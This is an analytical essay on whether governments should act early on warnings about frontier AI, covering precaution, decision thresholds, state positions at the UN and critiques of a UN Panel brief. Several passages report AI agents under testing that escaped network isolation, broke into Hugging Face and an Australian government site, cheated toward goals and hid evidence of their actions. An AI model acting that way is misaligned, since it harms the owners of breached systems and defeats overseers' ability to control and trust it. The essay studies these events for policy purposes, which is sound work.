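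Cass Sunstein, a US legal scholar, has made the best-known objection to strong precaution. He argues that refusing an activity also carries risks, so a rule against every unproven risk would forbid both the activity and the refusal. According to the UN Panel's preliminary report, radiologists already use AI to detect breast cancer earlier. If a government withdrew these tools until developers proved them safe, some patients would be diagnosed later, and the government could not prove the withdrawal safe either.

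This seems logically right, and it defeats strong precaution as a universal rule. It is a weaker objection to a strong rule for one class of product. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and most people accept that some patients will wait longer as a result. It is also sometimes possible to reduce one risk without increasing the other. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, describes the American dispute over nitrites in bacon. Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture kept nitrites legal, lowered the amount and made producers add a vitamin C compound that blocks the carcinogens. The residue in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection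 against botulism.

The UN Panel refuses to treat its uncertainty about loss of control as reassurance, which comes close to weak precaution. This reflects only the principle's point about evidence, which is that failing to find a danger after a poor search does not show that things are safe. The Rio Declaration adds that states should therefore not postpone measures, but the Panel leaves that decision to governments. Its reasoning is thus consistent with its non-prescriptive mandate.

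Elsewhere it comes closer to giving advice. According to Tucker and colleagues, the Panel's members observe that neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, and they present several layers of protection as the answer. This is in effect advice about engineering, but the members do not tell any government to make such layers compulsory.

### Whether states already have a duty to act

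Druzin and colleagues go much further and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to guard against the risk of extinction, whatever individual governments think of precaution.

One legal argument for early regulation starts from the premise that human extinction from AI would be an immense loss, and that scientists generally accept its probability is above zero, though they disagree about how high it is. The second premise is that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers existential risks as well as environmental ones. The third is that the right to life under human rights law requires states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as to refrain from unlawful killing. If precaution governs how states carry out that duty, they cannot wait for proof of the threat, and so they must regulate.

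The authors say that no existing law is adequate. They find that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI directly addresses extinction. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced models. This part of their case is slightly out of date, since the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes loss of control among the risks that participating developers must assess.

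The legal status of the precautionary principle looks like the weakest step in the argument. In 1998, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it customary law, which suggests that it did not yet have that status. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal contours "remain debated". The right to life is also difficult to invoke against the two states that matter most here. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty that protects it, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has long maintained that its duties under the Covenant stop at its own borders.

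Even if a court accepted the whole argument, a duty to regulate would not specify a regulation, and a government might claim to have met it with a reporting form. Courts are also slow. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on climate change in March 2023. The Court answered in July 2025, nearly 28 months later, and its opinion was not binding. A legal duty would therefore be of little use once a particular warning had arrived, but it might help beforehand by giving states that want an alert procedure something to cite against those that don't.

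The reasoning also has a gap that no court could fill. Almost every large undertaking carries a non-zero risk of something terrible, so a duty based on non-zero risk has no limit unless there is some way to weigh the probability of harm against the burden of preventing it.

### A rule for deciding

One candidate is to act when the loss that a measure would avert, on average, is greater than what the measure costs:

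p × L × r > C

Acting is justified if p × L × r > C, where p is the probability of harm, L is the loss if the harm occurs, r is the share of that loss that the action averts, and C is the cost of acting. Dividing both sides by L × r gives the threshold that p must exceed, C / (L × r).

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of new AI systems are dangerous, and that a monitoring scheme issues warnings for 80% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 systems, it would issue warnings for 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A government that receives a warning would therefore face a real danger in 80 cases out of 1,070, or about 7.5%.

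If the loss is 100 and a measure costing 1 would avert half of it, the threshold is 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2%. Since 7.5% is well above that, the government should act, even though more than nine in ten such warnings are false. If it acts on all 1,070 warnings, it spends 1,070 and averts a loss of 4,000.

Before the warning, the probability was 1%, which is below the threshold, and the government was right to do nothing. So even a poor warning can change what the right decision is. Acting would still be right if the scheme were a good deal worse, until it gave false alarms for nearly 40% of harmless systems. A poor track record among people who give warnings is therefore not enough to justify ignoring the next one, unless the record is poor relative to what is at stake.

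The rule compares acting with never acting, and governments usually have a third choice, which is to wait and see. Suppose one more year of research would settle the question for certain. Acting now yields a net gain of about 2.7 per warning on average. Waiting saves the cost of every false alarm, but the measure may work less well by then. With these numbers, waiting is better if the measure would still avert more than about 38% of the loss a year later, instead of the 50% it averts today. Below that, acting now is better. (Real research would leave some doubt, which favours acting a little more.)

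The case for early action depends heavily on how fast r falls. The UN Panel's most relevant finding may be its concern that safeguards designed today could fail against agents able to plan around them. If that is right, r is falling with every new generation of models. But if today's safeguards would work about as well in a year, the same warning supports spending that year on research.

### Why governments can agree on the danger and still disagree

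Two governments can accept the same 7.5% and reach opposite conclusions. The numbers below are again invented, with the loss fixed at 100.

| Situation | Cost of acting (C) | Share of loss averted (r) | Threshold for p | Decision at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 0.5 | 2% | Act |
| A state whose own companies build frontier AI | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | Do not act |
| A state without such companies, acting alone | 1 | 0.02 | 50% | Do not act |
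| States agree only to share incident reports | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1% | Act |
| States halt the training of new models | 20 | 0.9 | 22% | Do not act |

Any restriction costs more for a state that is home to the developers, so that state needs a higher probability of harm before acting makes sense. Another scientific report confirming the 7.5% probability would not change its decision, but it would have reason to act on the existing evidence if other states covered a little over a quarter of its costs.

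A state without developers, by contrast, would lose little by acting alone, but it would achieve almost nothing because it has no authority over the companies concerned. It therefore has good reason to call for international action instead. Most of the leaders who signed the Call for Control govern such states.

The last two rows matter for any argument about whether to "act" on a warning, because the same evidence can justify sharing incident reports without justifying a halt in training. People who say the science is too uncertain often have the halt in mind, but Chesterman and Hall, and others who say governments cannot wait, may be asking for something closer to the reports.

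### The trouble with invented numbers

The obvious objection is that nobody knows p. The UN Panel offers no estimate, and a minister who put 1% into the formula would be guessing. The formula can still show how much the guess matters. In the example, the minister should act if they thought before the warning that at least one system in 400 was dangerous. A minister who started at 1% should therefore act, while one who started at 0.1% should not, even though both understood the warning correctly. A fairly wide range of guesses leads to the same decision, but some informed people would make a guess that leads to a different one.

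The value chosen for L causes worse trouble. If extinction counts as a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.02%. The government should then act against every system, including those that set off no warning, and the monitoring scheme becomes pointless. With a still larger L, the formula would justify any measure, whatever its cost. This is the reverse of Sunstein's problem, and it affects every argument that combines a non-zero probability with an enormous loss, including the legal one. Defenders of precaution need a limit, perhaps a minimum standard of evidence before a danger enters the calculation. The Rio Declaration does require measures to be "cost-effective", but almost any measure meets that requirement if the loss is large enough.

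Critics also worry that governments will lock in bad rules. In 1977 the United States began to require a cancer warning on products containing the artificial sweetener saccharin. Scientists later concluded that saccharin did not pose that danger to people, but Congress did not drop the requirement until 2000. A measure's cost depends on how long it stays in force. If the measure in the example costs 1 a year and stays in force for four years, C is 4, the threshold rises to 8%, and a warning that implies a probability of 7.5% no longer justifies the measure. An expiry date can limit the cost, and a government that knows it tends to keep rules after the reasons for them are gone should demand stronger evidence for any rule without an expiry date. As Guterres' remark about losing a say implies, delay can also be hard to reverse, because people come to depend on unregulated systems.

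False alarms can also erode public trust. The monitoring scheme in the example produces about 12 false alarms for each real one, and after a dozen of them the public may stop listening. The formula can include this loss of trust as a further harm from each false alarm. That harm would have to reach nearly three times the cost of the measure itself before the government should stop acting on warnings. This seems unlikely for a cheap measure that few people notice, but it could easily happen for one that closes businesses or withdraws a popular product. It would help if officials said at the outset that they expected most alarms to be false, though they are usually reluctant to do so.

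### How often precaution has been a mistake

The weight these worries deserve depends partly on how common false alarms are. Hansen and Tickner tried to count them. The editors of the Agency's first volume of case studies had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts, collecting 88 alleged cases, most of them from a handful of works. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) contains an earlier version of the analysis.

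They accepted a case as genuine only if regulators had taken measures and later evidence showed with "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. For each case they looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at reviews by national ones, then at journal articles.

Only four of the 88 cases passed. The first was the saccharin label. In the second, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned, which it did not. In the third, the US Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow food to be irradiated to kill germs. In the fourth, the US government set out in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

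They found that the risk was real in about a third of the cases. Critics had called acid rain harmless, for example, but it damaged high-altitude spruce forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled at the time, as with long-term mobile phone use. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on, cases where critics had looked at only one of several dangers, and trade-offs such as nitrites. They conclude that the fear of false alarms "is misplaced".

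In the swine flu case, officials had roughly the numbers needed for the formula. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one died. The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million. Officials knew that the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have averted half of a loss in that range, the threshold was between 4% and 7%. Scientists at the time believed that no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic, so it was reasonable to believe the probability was higher than the threshold.

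The epidemic never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated, and some died as a result, but the budget figure doesn't include those deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea. By some accounts, a few members dismissed it during a break because distribution would take too long. President Ford's decision to prepare may well have been right on the evidence he had, even though the alarm proved false. The committee's failure to debate storage is easier to criticise.

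The 88 cases are accusations of false alarm that critics happened to publish, so "four out of 88" is not a reliable error rate for precaution. Nobody knows how many precautionary measures regulators took in total, or how many needless ones attracted no critic. The paper's claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed ones has a similar problem, because it compares the four with volumes of case studies that editors had compiled mainly to illustrate missed alarms.

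The treatment of unsettled cases matters even more. Hansen and Tickner do not count a regulation as a mistake until strong evidence of safety appears, even if there is no good evidence of harm. Such evidence of safety is hard to get. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. If every unsettled case proved to be a false alarm, the share of false alarms would rise from about 5% to nearly 40%. The true share is probably somewhere in between, and their strict standard puts their figure at the bottom of the range.

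They also ask only whether a risk existed. A regulation can cost far too much for the real but small risk it addresses, and their method would still classify it under "real risks". In the terms of the decision rule, they checked p but left out the cost of acting, which many of the critics were complaining about.

Finally, Hansen and Tickner count a warning as a false alarm only if regulators acted on it. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies later found none. Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner classify the scare as an "unregulated alarm" and do not count it, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell. By the same definition, neither the UN Panel, which has no power to regulate, nor the leaders who signed the Call for Control could ever raise a false alarm about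 AI.

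## The case for waiting and leaving decisions to states

Many people who oppose early international action accept that frontier AI could do serious harm, but doubt that an international body acting now would prevent much of it. In terms of the decision rule, they think the downsides of acting would be large and the harm averted small.

The breach of Hugging Face gives advocates of waiting a good example of how early rules can miss the danger. The agents got out while OpenAI was testing them for dangerous abilities, and a government that had responded to the general warnings of 2025 might well have required more such tests. Restrictions can also make it harder for victims to defend themselves. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable US tools were more restricted, according to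 The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Delaying the use of AI could also mean losing economic gains. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, under the right circumstances. If that gain built up evenly, a rule that delayed it by a year would cost the region about 0.4% of its output every year until it caught up. A slow licensing system could cause such a delay, though a requirement to report incidents would not.

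A global body might also be slow. Governments set up a UN expert group on autonomous weapons that first met in 2017. It agreed on a working definition of such weapons only in September 2026, according to a Russian foreign ministry official interviewed by the news agency Interfax.

AI companies might also capture an international regulator. They know the most about frontier models, so the regulator would depend on their expertise, and large developers could steer it towards standards that smaller rivals cannot afford. A voting majority of states could capture it too. In November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that the resolution's drafters oppose the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, and that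 Western governments voted against it. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but a regulator with the same voting rule could give orders to the countries where most of the developers are based, over those countries' objections.

Accountability is probably the best argument for waiting. If a national regulator bans a useful product, voters can remove the government that appointed it, but they have no similar way to hold an international official accountable. The argument is most convincing when it comes from governments that face competitive elections, which China's does not. Because the argument is about power, it counts heavily against a body that could license or halt models and very little against an office that receives incident reports.

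### What governments said in September 2026

The United States made the most direct case against international control. Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and would watch it through the Department of Justice, as Arab News reported. He called the risks a "hoax" and said the people now warning about AI had previously exaggerated global warming.

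Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, gave the Security Council a more careful version of the argument the next day. He said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or build new global structures, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports his view that each country's representatives should legislate for their own people, as American representatives would for Americans. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to help governments share good practice and build expertise at home.

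In September 2025 a Russian deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, warned the Council that the AI race, like an arms race, might threaten humanity's existence. But in the same speech he called it premature for the Council to discuss AI, complained that Western countries were over-represented there, and preferred existing expert forums, according to the Russian state agency TASS. A year later another Russian deputy ambassador told the Council that states should decide nationally how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, told the Assembly that generally accepted rules required all countries to participate on an equal footing, the Russian site Life.ru reported.

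Most developing countries did not ask for a delay. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to her country being handed standards it had not helped to shape, according to The Straits Times. Liberia's ambassador said the UN Security Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, but he warned against both too much and too little regulation (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) has the fullest account). These governments worry that rich countries will write safety rules that also keep the technology from poorer ones. A proposal that offered them access and a vote might therefore win their support even without new evidence of danger.

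### What China says and what it has signed

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position from Kratsios. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also wanted a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, according to the Russian technology site CNews. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", dpa-AFX reported. In a Council debate in November, he asked countries to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology and warned them against stretching the idea of national security or putting up technological barriers, according to the Arabic-language site Elbalad News.

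China's signatures are less impressive. In November 2023 it joined the United States and others in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In February 2025 it signed the Paris AI summit statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. Both are political statements without legal force. China did not sign the Call for Control at its launch, and it did not sign the separate Paris Declaration. The most specific step it has agreed to is the incident channel with Washington, which is outside the UN.

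Chinese officials more often point to China's own proposals. In May 2026, Fu listed two action plans, one for building AI skills in poorer countries and one for global governance, and an initiative on international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*. Inviting others to join such plans does not oblige China to open a laboratory or report an accident.

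China does regulate AI at home, with rules on algorithms and training data and mandatory labels for AI-generated content. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, reported that Chinese authorities also published a new version of their AI safety framework on 14 September, with updated risk categories and recommended safeguards. Zhang also relayed a Reuters report that two Chinese developers would brief the UN Security Council, but Xinhua's account of the meeting lists four guest speakers, none from a Chinese company.

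A framework that needs consensus would give every state a veto, and the United States has announced that it will refuse. China can therefore call for such a framework with almost no risk of being bound by it. Its speeches favour international action far more than American ones do, but the duties it has accepted are about as light as those the United States has accepted. None of this shows that China is insincere.

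### Six reasons, and whether evidence would remove them

The reasons for waiting fall into six groups. In the table, "better evidence" means stronger evidence that frontier AI is dangerous.

| Reason | Who gave it | Would better evidence remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is uncertain | United States; Russia on military AI | Mostly, if the government says what would persuade it |
| Sovereignty | United States, Russia | No |
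| Cost and rivalry | United States; developing countries over access | Partly |
| Distrust of whoever warns | United States, Russia | Only if a trusted source supplies it |
| Existing bodies suffice | United States, Russia | Partly; a visible failure would do more |
| Compliance could not be checked | Apparently no government that week | No, but better methods of checking would |

Kratsios argued from uncertainty, saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Oleg Postnikov, the Russian official interviewed by Interfax, made much the same argument about military AI. He thinks states must first agree on what "artificial intelligence" means. The best reply is that uncertainty is a reason to collect evidence, which governments would do through shared tests and incident reports. A government that cites uncertainty but refuses to share reports helps prolong the uncertainty it cites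 as a reason to wait. Kratsios can fairly answer that US agencies already work with developers on tests, but the agencies do not necessarily share what they learn with anyone else.

No discovery about AI would rebut the argument from sovereignty. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said that week that his country would never put international order above its own interests (Watkins, 2026, *International system 'broken' and US will continue to act alone, Rubio says*). The best reply is Australia's experience. On the day of the Council meeting, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australians do not elect anyone who regulates OpenAI, so if decisions are left to states, Australia's exposure depends largely on the United States. That gives Australia a good claim to prompt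 notice and perhaps compensation, but hardly to a body that could overrule the US Congress.

The objections about cost and rivalry are harder to answer. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, said that his country could not "put a throttle" on its innovators, according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*. But he also thought Trump and Xi Jinping could agree on narrow guardrails, including human oversight of command decisions. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by a Geneva security policy centre, responds to these objections by pointing to similar areas of agreement. It says governments with very different systems are converging on the same dangers, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and on similar remedies, including tests before release and quick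 incident reports. This is encouraging, but the evidence mixes laws with draft bills and companies' own policies, and countries with similar laws may still refuse to share information with each other.

For poorer countries, the main drawback is lost access. One response is to cover access and safety in the same agreement, for instance by training officials in those countries to test the models they import. That would not satisfy a government whose main complaint is that it cannot get enough chips.

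Trump's comparison with climate change expresses distrust of the people who warn. If the same people had been giving false warnings for decades, ignoring them would make some sense. More research will not help much, because someone who suspects the researchers will suspect the research. Testimony from people with no reason to exaggerate is more useful. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked another company, though this was embarrassing. Delangue's company was the victim, yet he told the Council to beware of fear-based narratives about AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). That makes him hard to dismiss as a professional alarmist, and he still suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do.

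Kratsios and Polyansky both argued that existing bodies suffice. Kratsios pointed to US institutions: tests with developers, clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities, and existing criminal law. Polyansky pointed to UN groups on information security and autonomous weapons. Both arguments have some merit. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that much of the relevant law already exists and that states need to connect it to AI. But criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done, and a group that discusses weapons has no obvious role in a commercial developer's training run. The breach at Hugging Face was a fair test of the existing arrangements, and the international response was slow.

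In the Council, Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised the problem of checking compliance. He asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. No government raised the problem, though governments have the most to lose from cheating. It is a serious objection to any limit on training, because a state that kept its promise could lose ground to one that cheated. States can begin with promises whose breach others would notice. How far inspection can go beyond those is a separate question.

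### Why neither state restrains itself

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race. If both choose restraint, each gets 0. A state with a lead in AI gains 3, and the other loses 3. Racing also endangers everyone, with an expected harm to each state of 1 if one races and 2 if both do. These numbers are invented.

| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
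| State A restrains | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 2 |
| State A races | A: 2, B: −4 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Each state gets 0 if both show restraint and −2 if both race, so both prefer joint restraint. But if B shows restraint, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraint. If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −4 by restraint. A should therefore race whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up with −2, although neither has misunderstood the danger. This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of sensible individual choices leading to a result that everyone dislikes.

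A convincing warning can change the states' incentives. Suppose both states learn that the expected harm is 4 if one of them races and 5 if both do, because one uncontrolled system would do most of the damage. Racing alone now yields 3 − 4, or −1, which is worse than joint restraint. But a state that restrains itself while the other races gets −7, compared with −5 if it races too. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the other has more than a two in three chance of doing the same.

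Better evidence can turn a state that wants to cheat into one that only fears being cheated. That is progress, because reassurance can help the second state but would be wasted on the first. Evidence alone would lead a state to slow down unilaterally only if it showed that doing so would greatly reduce the danger even while the other state raced.

Trump's stated view, that the risks are a hoax, does not fit this table. On that view, the expected harm is close to 0 and joint restraint only forgoes the benefits, so a government that believes it has no dilemma and prefers to race. It would have to accept that there is a danger before it had any interest in an agreement to restrain both sides.

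His boast about the American lead also weakens the argument from rivalry. A state that leads "by a lot" can accept a short delay for safety more easily than one that is barely ahead. The US should be less sure of its lead if it objects that it does not know how fast China is catching up.

### Bengio's claim that the race is a choice

Yoshua Bengio told the Council that "the race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices" made by the companies themselves, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He said citizens and governments should not accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in the race.

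This is plainly true in one sense, but it does not refute the table. Both states in the example choose to race and would do so again. They are trapped because neither can choose for the other. A company that stopped alone might only lose its customers to a competitor, and Bengio's remark gives its directors no reason to accept that.

Bengio's claim about what companies believe is better supported. Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, who wrote that the company understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first" because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. It also reports that several leading developers have called for a slowdown. If Coxon is right, Anthropic is in the position of the state that fears being cheated, and it might slow down if it trusted its rivals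 to do the same. Amodei pledged to the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe. A company that kept such a promise even when that put it at a real disadvantage would be good evidence for Bengio's view.

Bengio's argument is also stronger within a single country than between countries. A government can impose the same safety rule on all its developers at once, so none of them loses to a domestic rival by obeying. American companies say competition forces them to race, but that pressure exists partly because the United States has no such law. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, which is presumably why Bengio went on to ask for binding international rules. The race is a choice, but the two governments would have to make much of that choice jointly, and one of them has just told the Council that it does not want to do so.

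### Stated reasons and likely motives

A government's stated reason may differ from its motive, and every side can be suspected of self-interest. The United States may oppose global AI rules because they would constrain the leading country, and China, which is behind, may favour them for the same reason. Arab News reports that Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and that Amazon and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are said to have given as much. It also reports that an expected share offering could value Anthropic at about $2 trillion, so the people who warn about AI have money at stake as well.

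The donations explain less about policy on global oversight than they seem to. Altman asked the Council for international standards and a system for reporting incidents, which is far from the administration's position. If his money bought influence over that policy, it did not bring the two positions close together. It may have bought something else, such as a friendlier hearing on domestic rules, but a list of donors cannot show that. Records of who asked officials for what, and of whether policy changed afterwards, would be much better evidence.

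Trump evidently objects to the cost of AI regulation as well as to foreign bodies imposing it. If sovereignty were America's only objection to global rules, it could regulate strictly at home, and Kratsios did say that American legislators would regulate for Americans. But Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulations, according to The Indian Express.

The American decision to stay out of the Paris Declaration is harder to interpret. The declaration was voluntary, so the United States would not have given up any legal authority by signing. Kratsios' fear that dialogue will "drift" into governance could explain the decision, since governments do sometimes turn voluntary texts into law. A dislike of sharing information with rivals would explain it equally well. Offering the United States an exchange of incident reports, under a clause ruling out any later binding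 rules, would help show which explanation is right. If it still refused, drift was probably not its main worry.

The General Assembly approved the UN Panel's members in February 2026 over strong US objections, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). By September, investigators had established the main facts of the Hugging Face breach, but the US position on UN involvement had hardly changed. That suggests the US was not holding back because it was uncertain about the facts, although it could still dispute what they meant for future systems.

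In September, Russia told the Council that dialogue on AI should proceed by consensus. Two months later, it pushed its own resolution through a committee despite 57 votes against, so it apparently expects consensus only for other countries' proposals. Russia also complains that the West dominates the Council, but this seems an incomplete reason because Russia can veto any binding decision there. Its delegates may object more to who sets the agenda than to any risk of being bound.

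A serious incident at a Chinese laboratory would reveal the most about whether China means what it says about shared governance. If Beijing told Washington promptly and let the UN Panel see what had happened, its speeches on the subject would deserve a good deal of trust. If foreign governments first heard about the incident from a victim, they would have reason to think that China wanted rules mainly for the country leading in AI.

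## The view that the warnings name the wrong danger

Some people who reject the warnings about loss of control still want governments to act. They think the danger comes from companies that cut corners, and that talk of machines with goals of their own shifts some of the blame away from them. Tucker and colleagues, three AI researchers based in Sweden, applied this view to the UN Panel's brief in October 2026. They see the breach of Hugging Face as corporate misbehaviour, for which liability law already offers a remedy.

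If this view is right, a body that acts on the Panel's diagnosis may waste its effort. It might pay for research into how agents acquire goals when it should have asked OpenAI why agents in a hacking test could reach the internet.

### Four criticisms of the UN Panel's brief

Tucker and colleagues first ask why the Panel took up this incident before all others, and why it treated the breach as a problem of agents. The breach looks to them like a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. The Panel had at least a practical reason for its choice, since both companies had published accounts and METR had investigated. But it has not explained how it ranks subjects.

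The second criticism concerns the framing. On their account, the system did not fail at all. If a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces any norms, harmful shortcuts become the logical route. They think the Panel shifts blame from the developer to the model with phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail". (Artifactory is a tool for storing software packages.)

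Tucker and colleagues also object to how the Panel interprets what the agents wrote. The Panel's members say that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Yet they also write that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues answer that the agents' text reflects only what output is plausible given the training data and the input, so nobody should infer a motive from it.

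The Panel's members do discuss civil liability, and call it an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs. They also list difficulties: proving causation, defining reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel gives too much space to technical fixes and too little to a remedy that courts already have.

Their last complaint is that the Panel is opaque. The three researchers, with two colleagues, had argued this at length in Tech Policy Press in July. The Panel names its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. It published no declarations of its members' interests. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of such declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings. At the Intergovernmental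 Panel on Climate Change, a standing committee reviews them in confidence.

The five researchers want the UN Panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions and records of its deliberations, and to show where members disagree. They also want a conflict-of-interest committee that can make members stand aside, and pooled funding so that nobody can link a finding to one government's money. They want a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, which sits in a UN office that has its own policies to promote. They say none of this is evidence that the panel has been captured.

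This seems the best founded of the four criticisms, and the Panel could meet much of it without changing its science. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but a private disclosure does not help a minister who is deciding whether to trust the brief. Public disclosure became more pressing on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such an allegation would do less damage if anyone could look up the members' interests.

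### Whether negligence explains the breach

The Panel agrees with its critics on more points than their article suggests. In the UN Panel's press release, its members call neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" before raising their "more insidious and grave concern" about training. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as listing failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. People were responsible for all four. The Panel's members also write that the agents' goal-directed behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment.

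The dispute is over what was wrong besides the isolation. The agents would not have reached Hugging Face if OpenAI had isolated them properly, but the weak isolation would have done little harm if they had not looked for ways to cheat. Leaving agents poorly isolated is negligent however they behave, but people outside the company would still want to know how dangerous the agents are.

The Panel's argument rests on a distinction between error and misalignment. Common Dreams quotes its members explaining that developers can often reduce ordinary mistakes by making a system more competent. If a system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, better planning may strengthen the unwanted behaviour. Tucker and colleagues do not really refute this. They explain harmful shortcuts as the logical route for agents with a fixed goal and weak norms, which is much the same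 mechanism, and a more capable agent would presumably find more of these shortcuts.

Their objection to reading motives into text is stronger, particularly against the remark about sacrifice, which relies on what agents wrote. It does much less to weaken the finding that agents evaded network restrictions and hid evidence, because investigators can check actions without deciding whether the agents meant anything by them.

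Evidence on whether a careful company can reliably prevent such behaviour would settle the matter. If it can, the remaining task is to make companies careful, which is the purpose of negligence law. If agents keep getting around good safeguards, the Panel's graver reading gains support. One breach at a company with poor isolation doesn't show whether good safeguards would work.

### How far liability law reaches

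English law gives some support to the claim that a remedy exists. In August 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published the final version of a legal statement on harm caused by AI. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the statement concluded that existing principles of contract and tort cover most cases. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* explains that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Foreseeability depends on the system's abilities, its autonomy, and how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it.

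The statement is not binding, and an American court would apply American law. But if other courts reason similarly, the Panel's warning may help people who want to sue. A developer whose agents break into someone's systems in 2027 will find it hard to argue that this was unforeseeable when 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly have described it in detail. Talk of misalignment may therefore make it easier to blame the developer in court, even if it shifts blame to the model in newspapers.

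A more serious limitation of liability as a response to early warnings is that a court needs a claimant who has suffered a loss. If agents in a test conceal what they are doing and damage nothing, nobody can sue, and the company has little reason to tell anyone. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises a discussion in which participants proposed courts as one of six tools, which also included sector rules and proactive governance.

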